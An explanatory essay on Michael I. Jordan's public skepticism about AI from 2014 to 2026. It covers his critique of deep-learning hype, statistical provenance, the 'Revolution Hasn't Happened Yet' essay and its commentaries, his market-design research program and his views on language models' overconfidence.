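# Michael I. Jordan's skepticism about artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2026

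## What did Jordan argue about AI between 2014 and 2018?

Michael I. Jordan (born 1956) is an American computer scientist and statistician, an emeritus professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computing, in Paris. He is one of the founders of modern machine learning. Since 2014 he has argued in public that his field describes its achievements badly and pursues the wrong goal. His best-known statement of this view is the essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, which he first published on Medium in the spring of 2018. Wright (2018) recommended it to computing researchers that spring in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* republished it in 2019. Jordan had already given much of the reasoning in an interview and an online question session in 2014.

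In machine learning, a computer program improves its predictions or decisions by adjusting itself to data. A program that detects fraudulent card payments, for instance, starts with a set of adjustable numbers, compares its predictions with past payments whose outcome the bank already knows, and changes the numbers to reduce the error, so nobody has to write out the signs of fraud. A neural network is one such program. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ … xₙ by adjustable weights w₁ … wₙ, adds the products and another adjustable number b, and applies a nonlinear function f to the sum. The result, f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), feeds the next layer of units. Training usually relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from the last layer to find how much each weight contributed to the error and changes each weight accordingly. "Deep learning" means neural networks with many layers.

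Jordan's views carry weight because he built some of these methods. He took his doctorate in 1985 under David Rumelhart, whose work made backpropagation famous. In 1991 he and three co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, published the mixture of experts, in which several small networks split a task. A further network, which Schrepel calls a referee in *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem*, decides how much each expert counts for a given input. Many large language models (systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce language) now use a version of it, and a survey, *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), cites the 1991 paper. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced a topic model that treats each document as a mixture of topics, so a program can find themes nobody has labeled. Jordan also helped develop variational methods, which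 replace a probability calculation too large for any computer with an optimization problem that can be solved approximately. The BBVA Foundation's prize announcement, *Anil Jain y Michael I. Jordan, XVII Premio Fronteras del Conocimiento* (2025), counts these among the foundations of systems such as ChatGPT. His doctoral students include Andrew Ng and David Blei, and Yoshua Bengio was his postdoctoral researcher. In 2016 the journal *Science* reported that Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had ranked him the world's most influential computer scientist. EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia’s Dominant Player* (2016) explained that the ranking went beyond raw citation counts by considering how, and how recently, other papers had used a person's work. It gave Jordan 1,294 "highly influential" citations. The ranking measures how much other researchers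 built on his work, not whether he is right about where the field will go.

### Neural networks and the brain

In September 2014 Jordan answered questions from users of the discussion site Reddit. On 3 October the journalist Lee Gomes interviewed him for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which published the exchange as *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014). A blogger who had read both found that the interview added little to the Reddit session (*Thoughts Regarding Michael Jordan*, 2014).

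Jordan told Gomes that deep learning was largely a rebranding of neural networks, which date to the 1980s and, in some form, the 1960s. He said the current wave's main success, the convolutional network, a design for processing images, was already present in the previous wave. The blogger disputed the word "rebranding", which does sound dismissive on paper. Jordan had been warmer on Reddit, where he said he was happy with the new name because "deep" refers to layers, and other engineers build complex systems in layers all the time. He also called convolutional networks a good idea. He objected to the older name, "neural networks", and to what people read into it.

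Jordan called it "patently false" that deep learning draws on an understanding of how the brain works. He pointed out that real neurons have spikes and dendrites, which the units in a network lack. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through a curve, the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a statistical method from the 1950s that is not a model of a neuron. Backpropagation sends signals backwards through the layers, and he thought it was pretty clear that the brain doesn't do this. He also argued from experience, recalling on Reddit that researchers in his student days used only learning rules that a neuron could plausibly carry out, and that the systems grew much more powerful once Rumelhart dropped that restriction.

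Jordan thought that imitating the brain had held the work back in at least one important case. He still believed people should take inspiration wherever they find it, and he credited the brain's parallel workings with helping to move computer scientists away from strictly sequential machines in the early 1980s. But he thought it improper to cite the brain as evidence of what a system had achieved. He was harsher about chips designed to resemble neural circuits, because their builders had no learning algorithm to run on them and were trusting that one would turn up.

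Hinton answered in his own Reddit session that November. According to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014), he shared the worry about hype but insisted that much of the motivation for deep networks did come from looking at the brain. He also saw "a small chance" that the cortex really does backpropagation through several layers. The two men disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Hinton's claim was about where ideas come from, which Jordan had already conceded, and Hinton too thought the field was probably far from knowing how the brain learns.

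Jordan reasoned about computer vision in much the same way. Face recognition worked, and programs could name a cup or a dog in a picture. But people can also handle cluttered scenes and huge numbers of categories, and ask what would happen if they sat down on an object they see. He said that declaring vision solved was like claiming to have solved all of physics because an apple had fallen from a tree. He expected further progress, in small steps from narrow tasks to broader ones.

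### False positives and error bars

The most technical part of the interview concerns "big data", the then-fashionable practice of mining very large databases. Jordan had chaired the committee that produced the National Research Council's *Frontiers in Massive Data Analysis* (2013), which already noted in its introduction that expectations had surged along with the data.

His argument starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as age, income, city or whether the person cycles to work. An analyst looks for combinations of columns that predict some outcome, such as a heart attack. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns, so with enough columns some combination will predict the outcome perfectly by luck.

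For example, suppose there are 20 patients, 10 of whom have had a heart attack, and an attribute as random as a coin toss. The chance that it matches the outcome in all 20 patients is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An analyst who checks ten such attributes will almost certainly find no perfect match, but one who checks ten million should expect to find nine or ten, all worthless as predictors. Combining attributes into rules easily produces that many candidates. If a rule may require, forbid or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, 20 attributes allow 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion, and 168 attributes allow more rules than there are atoms in the observable universe.

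Each new patient halves the chance of a lucky match, but each new column triples the number of rules. On this crude count, a database needs about eight new patients for every five new columns to keep the risk of a lucky match from rising. If columns are added faster than that, hypotheses outgrow the data. Jordan complained that companies and laboratories were adding columns by the million and reporting what they found without error bars, which show the range of uncertainty around each estimate.

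Jordan mentioned statisticians' methods for controlling the "familywise" error, the chance of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, that chance is 64%, so the analyst has to require stronger evidence from each test. Many of these methods were about 30 years old, and few people had studied how to run them at the scale of modern databases.

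He compared data analysis to bridge building. A society that builds thousands of bridges with no science behind them will get some good bridges and some disasters, and won't know in advance which are which. Civil engineers eventually learned to give guarantees, and he expected data analysts to need decades to do the same, with a "big-data winter" of lost funding on the way. The analogy proved more important than the forecast, because he built the essay around it four years later.

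### The quarrel over the headline

*IEEE Spectrum* put "the Delusions of Big Data" in the headline, and the magazine warned in its opening paragraph of catastrophes of analysis and a "fool's errand" in chip design. Jordan objected on the blog of his Berkeley laboratory, the AMPLab, in a post whose title made fun of provocative headlines. Domagoj (2014) shared the post's central sentence with a university mailing list in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*. Jordan did not think big data was a delusion at all; "rather, it's a transformative topic" that was changing both academia and society.

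A contributor who signed as Bob sided with Jordan in a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Gomes replied in the comments that he had the conversation on tape and that Jordan had read and approved the edited transcript, except for the headline and lead-in. He listed Jordan's harshest remarks and asked readers whether the headline was really so far off. At least one reader had compared the two and saw no glaring difference.

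The transcript partly supports both men. Jordan did say the harsh things and predict a bust. But in the same interview he called data analysis real and needed, and on medical data he told Gomes that one could be neither completely a skeptic nor completely an optimist. He said the bridge disasters would follow if people ignored error bars and how the data came about, while the lead-in presented them as likely. Quoting Jordan's 2014 views from the top of that page therefore makes his pessimism seem more sweeping than it was in the interview.

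### The ultrasound scan

The essay opens with a story from about fourteen years earlier, when Jordan's wife was pregnant and had an ultrasound. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the heart of the fetus, explained that they were markers for Down syndrome, and told the couple that their risk had gone up to 1 in 20. They could find out for certain through amniocentesis, which draws fluid from the womb with a needle, but the procedure carried a risk of roughly 1 in 300 of killing the fetus.

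Jordan traced the first number to a British study from about a decade earlier, which had established the spots, a buildup of calcium, as a predictor of Down syndrome. He noticed that the hospital's scanner had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the machine in the study. A sharper machine could show specks that the older one missed, and he told the geneticist that the spots were probably "white noise". She said this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had started to rise a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy girl.

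Jordan does not do the arithmetic in the essay, so the figures here are again invented. Suppose that 100 fetuses in 40,000 have Down syndrome, and that the old scanner shows spots in 21 of those 100 and in 399 of the other 39,900. Then 21 of the 420 fetuses with spots are affected, or 1 in 20. Now suppose the sharper scanner also picks up harmless specks in a tenth of the fetuses that would have looked clear before. About 29 affected and 4,349 unaffected fetuses now show spots, so the chance that a fetus with spots has Down syndrome drops to about 1 in 150.

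If 300 women with a 1 in 20 risk take the test, it finds 15 affected fetuses and ends one pregnancy. If their risk is 1 in 150, it finds two and still ends one pregnancy. The parents decide how to weigh those outcomes, but they cannot do so properly with a risk figure from a different machine.

By Jordan's account, the British study was sound and the geneticist read the screen correctly. The error was applying the study's result in a different place and time without checking whether it still held. Jordan borrowed the term "provenance" from database researchers to describe where data came from, what people inferred from it, and whether that inference holds in the present case. A trained statistician with a personal stake can work this out for one scan. Jordan wanted a medical system that would do it for everybody, including families without a statistician.

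Jordan inferred the scanner explanation, and the geneticist's remark about rising diagnoses supports it but does not prove it. He adds, based on a rough calculation he does not print, that thousands of people worldwide must have received the same news on the same day, and that some babies died needlessly as a result. His point about provenance holds even if that estimate is far too high.

### Three goals under one name

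Jordan writes that most of what people were calling AI in 2018 was what researchers had called machine learning for decades. Amazon was already using machine learning around 2000 to detect fraud and predict its supply chain. He distinguishes three aims that people had conflated by calling them all AI.

*Human-imitative AI* is Jordan's name for the original aspiration of the 1950s, a machine that thinks at a human level and seems mentally to be one of us. *Intelligence augmentation* uses computation and data to extend what people can do. For example, a search engine extends memory, and a translation program extends the range of people someone can talk to. *Intelligent infrastructure* is a web of data, computation and physical things that supports the human life around it, such as a society-wide medical system that carries test results and research findings between doctors and devices and keeps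 track of their provenance. Jordan's answer to a question in the 2014 interview was clearly an earlier version of this last idea. Asked whether a machine would pass the Turing test by passing for human in conversation, he replied that intelligence need not be in a single entity and that he could notice the infrastructure around him getting more intelligent. He said that by "intelligent" he meant useful.

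He supports the distinction with some history. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence", apparently to set his research apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. McCarthy favored logic, while Wiener relied on statistics and control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems. Those two fields produced most of the recent successes now called AI. Jordan notes that backpropagation has roots in control theory, and that engineers used an early form of it to plan the thrusts of the Apollo spacecraft. On this account, the pursuit of human-like thought contributed rather little to recent progress.

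### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Jordan doubts that human-imitative AI is the best route to the other two goals. He argues that it is still very far away, despite what newspapers suggest. He considers it more important that success at human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the problems of augmentation and infrastructure.

Jordan uses self-driving cars to argue that imitating human intelligence is not sufficient. Cars that drove as people do would leave a city with the traffic it already has. He expects a good transport system to look more like air-traffic control, with vehicles and the network exchanging data, than like today's inattentive drivers who each look only ahead. The hard problems would then be in coordination. The BBVA Foundation illustrates his later research with a small example, a navigation app that sends a thousand people down the same road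 to the airport and so creates the jam they hoped to avoid. Each recommendation is fine on its own, and improving each driver's recommendation separately would not prevent the jam. This half of the argument seems strong, but it does not show that imitation is useless. A car still has to see the road, and Jordan counts computer vision among the areas where work close to human-imitative AI had done well.

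Jordan uses older branches of engineering to argue that building useful systems does not require imitating human intelligence first. Chemical engineers developed principles about flows and reactions at scale and used them to build factories. They did not first build an "artificial chemist" to work out the design. Civil engineering likewise did not begin with an attempt to create an artificial bricklayer.

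The history shows that factories did not need an artificial chemist. It is less clear that it answers the people Jordan has in mind, who think a machine with human-level thought would be the best bet for solving the other problems. Artificial chemists did not exist in the nineteenth century, but if a cheap, tireless one had been available, factory owners would presumably have used it. Similarly, a tireless machine with Jordan's abilities might have caught the scanner problem in every hospital. Jordan anticipates this objection and replies that human reasoning has lapses and biases, and did not evolve for decisions on the scale of a national medical system. He dismisses the further suggestion that a machine could imitate human intelligence, correct its faults and scale it up as needed, calling this science fiction and no basis for a strategy. That reply works if such machines are a long way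 off, but it is much weaker if they are near.

### A new branch of engineering

Jordan wants a discipline that would build on data and learning as civil engineering builds on physics. It would use ideas that were made precise in the twentieth century, such as information, algorithm, uncertainty and optimization. People are already combining these ideas into systems that affect millions, much as they built bridges before there was a science of bridges. Some of these systems are failing in ways nobody foresaw.

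Jordan lists problems that the new discipline would have to solve and that research on human-like machines tends to neglect. Knowledge is spread across many places, changes fast and is inconsistent. There is a lot of data on a few people and very little on most. Competing hospitals and companies have reasons not to share what they know. Infrastructure that links people also needs incentives and prices, an economic idea that he developed much further in later years. Because most of the data comes from people, he wants the social sciences and the humanities involved from the start, with universities bringing the disciplines together. Wright singled out this passage. Jordan declines to name the new field, and asks only that people who keep calling it AI remember how little the label explains.

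Jordan remained very interested in the older goal of human-imitative AI, and he complained that excitement over deep learning was drawing attention away from its hard problems: bringing meaning and reasoning into language systems, representing cause and effect, handling uncertainty, and building systems that form and pursue long-term goals.

### Forecasts, recommendations and complaints about a word

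Jordan mixes forecasts with other kinds of claims without much warning, sometimes within a paragraph, and readers have tended to accept or reject them all together. The forecasts are the claims that events can prove wrong. In 2014, he forecast a big-data winter, the only one of these predictions with a definite date, and said that proper error guarantees were decades away. In 2018, he said that human-imitative AI was very far off and that computers would not match people at abstract reasoning about real situations for the foreseeable future.

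Jordan recommended attaching error bars to predictions, tracking the provenance of data, working on augmentation and infrastructure for their own sake, and founding the engineering discipline. Events cannot refute these recommendations in the same way, though they can make them seem more or less urgent. For example, a hospital that applies the results of an old study to images from a new scanner has a problem however good its software becomes.

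Jordan objects to the terms "neuron", "deep learning" and, above all, "AI". These objections are partly a matter of taste, and readers who don't care about labels lose little by skipping that part. But his objection to "AI" includes a factual claim, which the essay doesn't test, that a single vague acronym keeps people from seeing which problems they face.

Jordan's "neither sufficient nor necessary" claim is about how the goals relate, so it fits none of these headings. His recommendation to pursue infrastructure directly rests on it. The "not sufficient" part needs no forecast, since traffic would have to be coordinated even if every car had a superb driver. The "not necessary" part does depend on a forecast if somebody proposes waiting for the artificial chemist, because Jordan's reason for not waiting is that it will take a long time to arrive.

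## What did critics object, and what would Jordan build instead of human-like AI?

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Jordan's essay in 2019 with eleven commentaries and his rejoinder. Many commentators accepted his case for setting human-imitative AI aside and looking at other problems. Jordan named two who did not, the technology executive Brendan McCord and the financial economist Andrew Lo, and was grateful to them for making him spell out what he would do instead. His answer was to learn from markets, an approach he has worked on ever since.

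### The eleven commentaries

McCord asked what should guide researchers if the brain does not. In a passage Jordan quotes, McCord found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be". The question was fair, because the essay had listed problems for a new engineering discipline but had not described in detail another kind of intelligence that engineers might copy.

McCord also accused Jordan of contradicting himself about whether there was a revolution. Jordan replied that easy data collection, computing sold as a utility and effective analysis at massive scale are revolutionary forces. He said these forces had created problems, and that he would speak of a revolution once people had solved them. The distinction is sound, but it makes the essay's title a milder claim than it sounds.

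Lo wanted researchers to model human beings computationally, including their lapses and frailties, and then design programs that improve their decisions. Jordan had pointed to the same lapses in his essay, but he considered Lo's proposal intelligence augmentation under another name (he suggested "stupidity mitigation"), and he doubted that modeling a weakness is the best way to avoid it. His doubt seems hasty, because anyone who designs a market needs to know how real buyers misjudge prices and risks. Jordan (2025) later put behavioral economics, the study of such misjudgments, on his own research agenda in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*.

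The statistician David Donoho mostly sided with Jordan and supplied the phrase that people remember from the discussion, "recycled intelligence." He used it to describe programs that record what people do when they face a task and reuse those records to make new decisions. These decisions score about as well as a human's, without the fatigue, but Donoho warned that they can be systematically wrong. A spellchecker, for instance, is about as likely to embarrass a careful speller as to help. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), a blog post for economists, takes its title from the phrase and quotes Donoho at length.

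Donoho added that recycled intelligence does not deserve to be called augmentation, because it does not extend the range of what humans can do. This objection applies awkwardly to translation programs, which Jordan had given as an example of augmentation. A translation program lets a traveler do something new, but because it learns from human translators, it adds little to what humanity could already do. Jordan did not address this point. He called the phrase "recycled intelligence" spot-on for supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labeled, but noted that it does not fit AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo tried vast numbers of moves in a simulator and kept what worked. A program that learns this way can go beyond its human examples wherever a computer can score the attempts.

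Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence”*, praised Jordan's demand that systems work as their makers claim, but thought his essay lacked an important historical lesson and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge. Jordan read her commentary as a return to an old quarrel between AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. He declined to join either camp because neither had shown much interest in his own fields, such as statistics and optimization. If pressed, he would choose human-computer interaction, because he cared more about connecting computers with the outside world than about exploring an inner world.

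*Artificial Intelligence versus Intelligence Engineering* (Welling, 2019) drew attention to the role of industry. Jordan agreed that it was essential, but was angry at companies that keep promising AI will solve problems it is not remotely ready to solve. He thought these promises let them avoid rethinking an easy, unhealthy business model, and said he had a particular company in mind.

Jordan also joked about false positives, which he had long warned about, by saying that the commentaries he had looked at so far fit the hypothesis that West Coast researchers agree with him and East Coast researchers don't.

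### An objection from results

Stephen Hanson, a brain scientist at Rutgers University, thought Jordan was ignoring what had already happened. In the title of his rebuttal to Jordan's essay, he declared that the revolution was here and was the real thing. The two debated in June 2021 in a recorded conversation, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson recalled that Google researchers he met at a conference around 2017 had a translation program that worked phenomenally well, although they knew little about syntax and were not really working with a linguist. Jordan said he didn't think this would be very successful in the real world. Hanson answered that people were already using it successfully.

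Jordan did not contest that. He turned to the companies he admired, and said he preferred those that create markets, such as Amazon and Alibaba, to Google, whose great contribution he said was the search box of the 1990s. When Hanson brought up DeepMind's work on protein folding, Jordan called it a real contribution to knowledge, but said it was not AI because it combined optimization and biology through good engineering. This distinction is harmless as a point about words, but it is a problem in an argument about which research produces useful results, because if every useful result counts as engineering, no result can count in favor of AI.

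Hanson, however, complained that nobody understood why such large networks work, and he expected another backlash against them. Jordan was less bothered by this and more interested in what happens when such systems interact with people who have their own aims. He remarked that economies learn too.

### A city's food supply

That remark goes back to his reply to McCord, in which he imagined Martian computer scientists studying Earth for ideas. They would notice brains, find them too complicated, and look for something else. They might then see that nearly every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, every day. Farmers, truckers, wholesalers and cooks make this happen without a central plan, each knowing a small part of the system and making local decisions. Jordan argues that the system is intelligent by any reasonable definition, since it adapts, survives shocks,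 works in villages and capitals, and has run for thousands of years.

This answers McCord's question by naming a second intelligence whose principles are better understood than the brain's, but it does not show that this intelligence could replace the brain's. A food supply cannot prove a theorem or diagnose a rash, and its parts are people, so it already relies on human brains. Jordan replies to the last point that many market decisions require little of the person making them, so simple programs could make them instead. He describes market intelligence as complementary to the kind that classical AI researchers pursue.

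The 2025 paper gives a smaller example of the same idea. A mouse learns that the left branch of a maze holds twice as much food as the right. It would do best by always going left, but real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose there are 30 mice, with 20 pellets on the left and 10 on the right. If every mouse goes left, the 10 pellets on the right are wasted. If each mouse goes left two-thirds of the time, about 20 mice find the 20 pellets on the left and about 10 find the 10 on the right, so a habit that looks foolish in one mouse works well for the group. Jordan says only that this evolutionary explanation is appealing.

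### The road to the airport

In the Center for Data Innovation's *5 Qs for Dr. Michael I. Jordan* (2020), Jordan said that most recent AI had a single agent learn from a dataset and make one decision in a limited environment. He used the example of a navigation app to show what goes wrong when many people follow such decisions at once: the app sends too many drivers down the same road to the airport and jams it.

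Suppose 1,000 drivers set out together. The fast road takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 25 cars on it. The back road always takes 40 minutes. If an app sends everyone down the fast road, the trip takes an hour. A better app watches the traffic and diverts drivers until neither road is quicker. This happens with 500 cars on each, when both take 40 minutes, so the fast road no longer saves anyone time. If only 250 drivers used the fast road, they would arrive in 30 minutes, ten minutes sooner than before, and the other 750 would still take 40.

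A clever enough app could choose the 250 drivers itself, but it wouldn't know who is about to miss a flight. Jordan thinks large technology companies are wrong to assume that a computer should work out what people want from data about them. In his view, no company could collect enough data to know such specific, momentary wishes, and people would not want it to. He would let drivers say how much the faster route is worth to them that day. In his sketch of a two-way market, street segments bid for drivers, and drivers decide on the spot whether to pay. At the right price, the 250 drivers willing to pay most to save the ten minutes choose the fast road.

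Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A rich driver with an hour to spare may outbid a nurse who is late for work. Jordan mentions that drivers might spend "some currency", which could include travel credits given equally to everyone, but he does not develop the idea. Another difficulty is that people often don't know what they want until they have tried it. In a profile by the engineers' magazine The Institute (2021), Jordan described a research agenda in which agents learn their own preferences by experimenting, while market mechanisms reward them for gathering useful data and coordinating their choices.

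### Markets for songs and for data

In the 2025 paper, Jordan turns these sketches into a program that would combine three ways of thinking. Computational thinking means designing procedures that run at scale, inferential thinking means drawing conclusions about cases outside the data and stating how uncertain they are, and economic thinking means reasoning about incentives. Universities already teach these in pairs: machine learning joins computation with inference, econometrics joins inference with economics, and algorithmic game theory joins economics with computation. Jordan finds that almost nobody teaches all three together.

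On the economic side, the main tool is mechanism design, which means designing rules under which self-interested players will produce a desired outcome. Game theory is used for the reverse problem of predicting what such players will do under given rules.

Jordan's first example is recorded music. On an ordinary streaming service, listeners pay the platform or sit through ads, and the platform has little incentive to pass money on to musicians. Jordan describes a market with brands as a third party. One recommendation system matches songs with listeners, and another matches songs with brands that need music for their ads. When a brand uses a song, the artist gets paid immediately. Other brands can see how the audience reacted and may approach the same artist.

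This market exists at United Masters. Jordan sits on the company's board and advised on the design. By his figures, it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, and its customers include the NBA and the audio company Bose. He presents it as a collectivist AI system that has created jobs. But the number of musicians who sign up is weak evidence of how many earn a living, and he gives no incomes to compare with those from streaming. He also observes that streaming platforms have a strong incentive to replace musicians with generated music. A brand that needs a short piece of music has the same incentive.

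His second case is a data market with three layers. A user pays a platform a fee, say for access to credit, and the platform improves its service by learning from the user's data. Fees often don't cover the platform's costs, so it sells data to outside buyers. The user then loses privacy without limit, gets nothing for it, and may well leave. One remedy is an auditable contract in which the platform promises to add a set amount of random noise to the data before selling it.

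Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 20% of 10,000 borrowers have missed a payment, and that the platform flips each yes-or-no record with a one-in-four chance. About 35% of the records will then show a missed payment. A buyer who knows the flipping rate can work back to 20%, but more than half of the borrowers marked as late actually paid on time, so no single record proves much. This protection makes the buyer's estimate less precise, raising its standard error from 0.4 percentage points to about 1.

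Users prefer platforms that add noise to their data, but buyers pay less for noisy data, so each platform must balance the two. Jordan treats this as a game in which some players move first and anticipate how the others will respond. The outcome depends on what each player values. He assumes users will shop around for privacy. If they don't read the terms, or have only one lender available, the platform has little reason to add any noise.

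### Contracts for a regulator

The most original part of the program concerns regulators who must judge products that companies know more about than the regulators do. Jordan imagines an agency that approves self-driving vehicles on the basis of trials, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Statisticians know how to limit the errors of such a trial. But the vehicles aren't a random sample, because companies choose which ones to submit with profit in mind.

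Suppose, using invented numbers, that approval is worth 1,000 to a company, a trial costs it 10, and an unsafe vehicle passes 5% of the time. The maker of an unsafe vehicle can expect to gain 5% of 1,000, or 50, from a trial that costs 10, so it applies. If 1,000 unsafe vehicles and 100 safe ones enter, and the safe ones pass 80% of the time, the agency approves 50 unsafe vehicles and 80 safe ones. About 38% of the approved vehicles are unsafe, even though the test rejects 95% of unsafe vehicles. Applying with an unsafe vehicle stops being profitable only when the pass rate for unsafe vehicles falls to 1%, where the expected gain of 10 equals the cost of the trial. A test that strict will also reject more safe vehicles.

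Stephen Bates, Jordan and two colleagues worked out a more flexible answer with *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the trial data by a rule fixed in advance. Its expected value must be at most 1 if the hypothesis under test (here, that the vehicle is unsafe) is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence of safety. An unsafe vehicle has at most a 5% chance of getting an e-value of 20 or more, because otherwise the expected value would exceed 1.

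The agency then caps the value of a license at the cost of the trial times the e-value. An unsafe vehicle has an expected e-value of at most 1, so its maker can expect at most 10 back from a trial that cost 10. Companies therefore can't expect to profit from bluffing, and the agency doesn't have to guess how many are doing it. In the example above, a pass at the 5% level corresponds to an e-value of 20, which justifies a license worth 200, but the agency was granting one worth 1,000.

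Companies also differ in what they know about their own vehicles, so the agency offers a menu of licenses. Suppose a trial can end in a poor, good or excellent result. License A is worth 1,000 and requires an excellent result. License B is worth 100, perhaps because it covers only a small fleet, and requires only a good result.

| | Unsafe vehicle | Decent vehicle | Outstanding vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
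| Chance of a good result | 9% | 80% | 35% |
| Chance of an excellent result | 1% | 5% | 60% |
| Expected value of license A | 10 | 50 | 600 |
| Expected value of license B | 10 | 85 | 95 |

The maker of the outstanding vehicle picks A and the maker of the decent one picks B, each using knowledge that the agency lacks. The maker of the unsafe vehicle gains nothing from either option.

The mathematics is sound, but it relies on conditions an agency may not control. The agency must be able to cap the value of a license, but a start-up whose share price jumps when it announces a trial profits whatever the result. The trial must also measure how the vehicle behaves on the road. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. The guarantee fails for a product like that, because an unsafe vehicle no longer has an expected e-value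 of at most 1.

### How far the program has got

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical part of the program that needs no market, corrects the output of a large general model with a small number of local measurements. Jordan and four co-authors published it in 2023. Suppose a model flags 8% of a hospital's 10,000 scans. Doctors check 400 of the scans at random and find that the model flagged 8% of those, but only 5% were affected. The hospital then subtracts three percentage points from the model's overall rate and computes error bars that allow for the small sample. A check like this could have exposed the problem with the new ultrasound machine, but it corrects only the overall rate and does not tell any one couple whether their scan is a false alarm.

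Jordan offers United Masters as a working example of his markets, while the data market and the vehicle contracts exist only as models. Using prices to reduce traffic is much older than his proposal. Singapore began charging drivers to enter its center in 1975, but it set a fee and did not need street segments that bid for drivers.

Online advertising is probably the largest existing combination of machine learning and market design. Jordan says the internet's builders gave little thought to mechanism design except in advertising, and he calls advertising's effect on social welfare a mixed bag. This weakens his suggestion that social intelligence can be "naturally aligned with human welfare". The same mathematics can maximize a platform's revenue or the public's benefit, and the platform's owner usually decides which.

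Jordan grants that markets fail and need regulation. In the rejoinder he compared them to gravity, which sometimes brings down bridges and which civil engineers can't ignore. The comparison is a little generous to markets, because companies, unlike gravity, change their behavior when a regulator changes the rules.

Very capable AI agents would undercut the claim that no computer can know what a person wants at a given moment, since an assistant that reads someone's calendar and messages may be able to tell that they are late. But the assistant could then bid for the road on its owner's behalf, which would make the market work better. Jordan points out that more data does not remove the uncertainty that arises when people have reasons to hide what they know. More computing power would not remove it either, and the same uncertainty would arise among software agents with opposing interests.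 Such agents might make his mechanisms more necessary, though the agents would also be better at finding loopholes in them.

The threat to his promise of jobs is more serious. In the music market, brands pay musicians because they want something that musicians can supply. If a machine supplies it as well and more cheaply, the money will go to the machine's owner, even in a perfectly designed market.

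## What does Jordan say about language models, AGI and the risk of extinction?

Jordan held most of his present view of language models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In December 2021 he and six co-authors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, argued in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous rather than social. In the abstract of a talk, which the blog New Savanna reproduced in April 2023, he describes intelligence as belonging to the whole system as much as to any single agent.

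His opinion of how well the systems work has changed more. When he debated Hanson in 2021, he doubted that translation programs built without much linguistics would succeed in the real world. In August 2025 he said on the Thriving on Overload podcast, in *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), that language models were "surprisingly good", though he still called the method brute force. On the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast, in *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he granted that they have in some ways solved the old AI problem, if one defines it as narrowly as the Turing test does. He still thinks that building a machine to rival a person is a poor aim.

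### A person or a culture

Jordan argued in July 2025 that language models belong to the machine learning tradition. Their builders use the same gradient-based methods as before to adjust the parameters of a large predictive system, and the main novelty is the data, which is human language in enormous quantities. The output is fluent enough to seem to come from a human-like entity, which he thinks is why people started saying "AI" again.

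Jordan thinks someone who talks to a language model is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people who wrote its training text. Where many of them agree, the model can turn their agreement into a useful abstraction. He therefore thinks comparing a language model to a culture is as good an analogy as comparing it to a person. Like language models, cultures store stories, opinions and abstractions, and he adds that they have personalities.

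The analogy usefully draws attention to the contributors. In November 2026 Jordan told Schrepel that AI summaries had weakened people's incentive to write for Wikipedia, which also hurts the models if they depend on such writing. He also saw little sense in a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything", because people keep much of their knowledge local, for privacy or competitive advantage.

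It is less good at describing what the systems do. An agent built on a language model can take an instruction and write and run programs for hours, which a culture doesn't do. Developers also train many models further by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score, much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo, so part of the models' skill comes from practice rather than human text.

### Do language models know what they know?

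Jordan's most specific complaint about language models is that they handle uncertainty poorly, a complaint he had also made about earlier technology. In August 2025 he said that they take little account of error bars and tend to be "oversure", then completely change their answers later in the conversation. In his 2025 paper he suggested that they seem to reason about uncertainty partly because the people who wrote the training text did. He doubted that anyone could trust them with high-stakes decisions until researchers made uncertainty a central concern.

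The study he cites there supports him. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident and Amplify Human Bias*, gave five models reasoning problems with known answers and asked how confident they were. All five overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%. People were about as accurate as the better models and far less overconfident.

Asked in May 2026 why language models have so little idea of their own confidence, Jordan replied that all they do is predict the next word. This explanation is weaker than his observation, because predicting the next word means giving each candidate a probability, and the usual training penalty is lowest on average when those probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose "yes" follows a certain kind of question 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A model that gives "yes" the probability p has an average penalty of −0.7 log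 p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is exactly 0.7. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely after it was trained to predict the next word, and much less closely after the later training that made it a chatbot.

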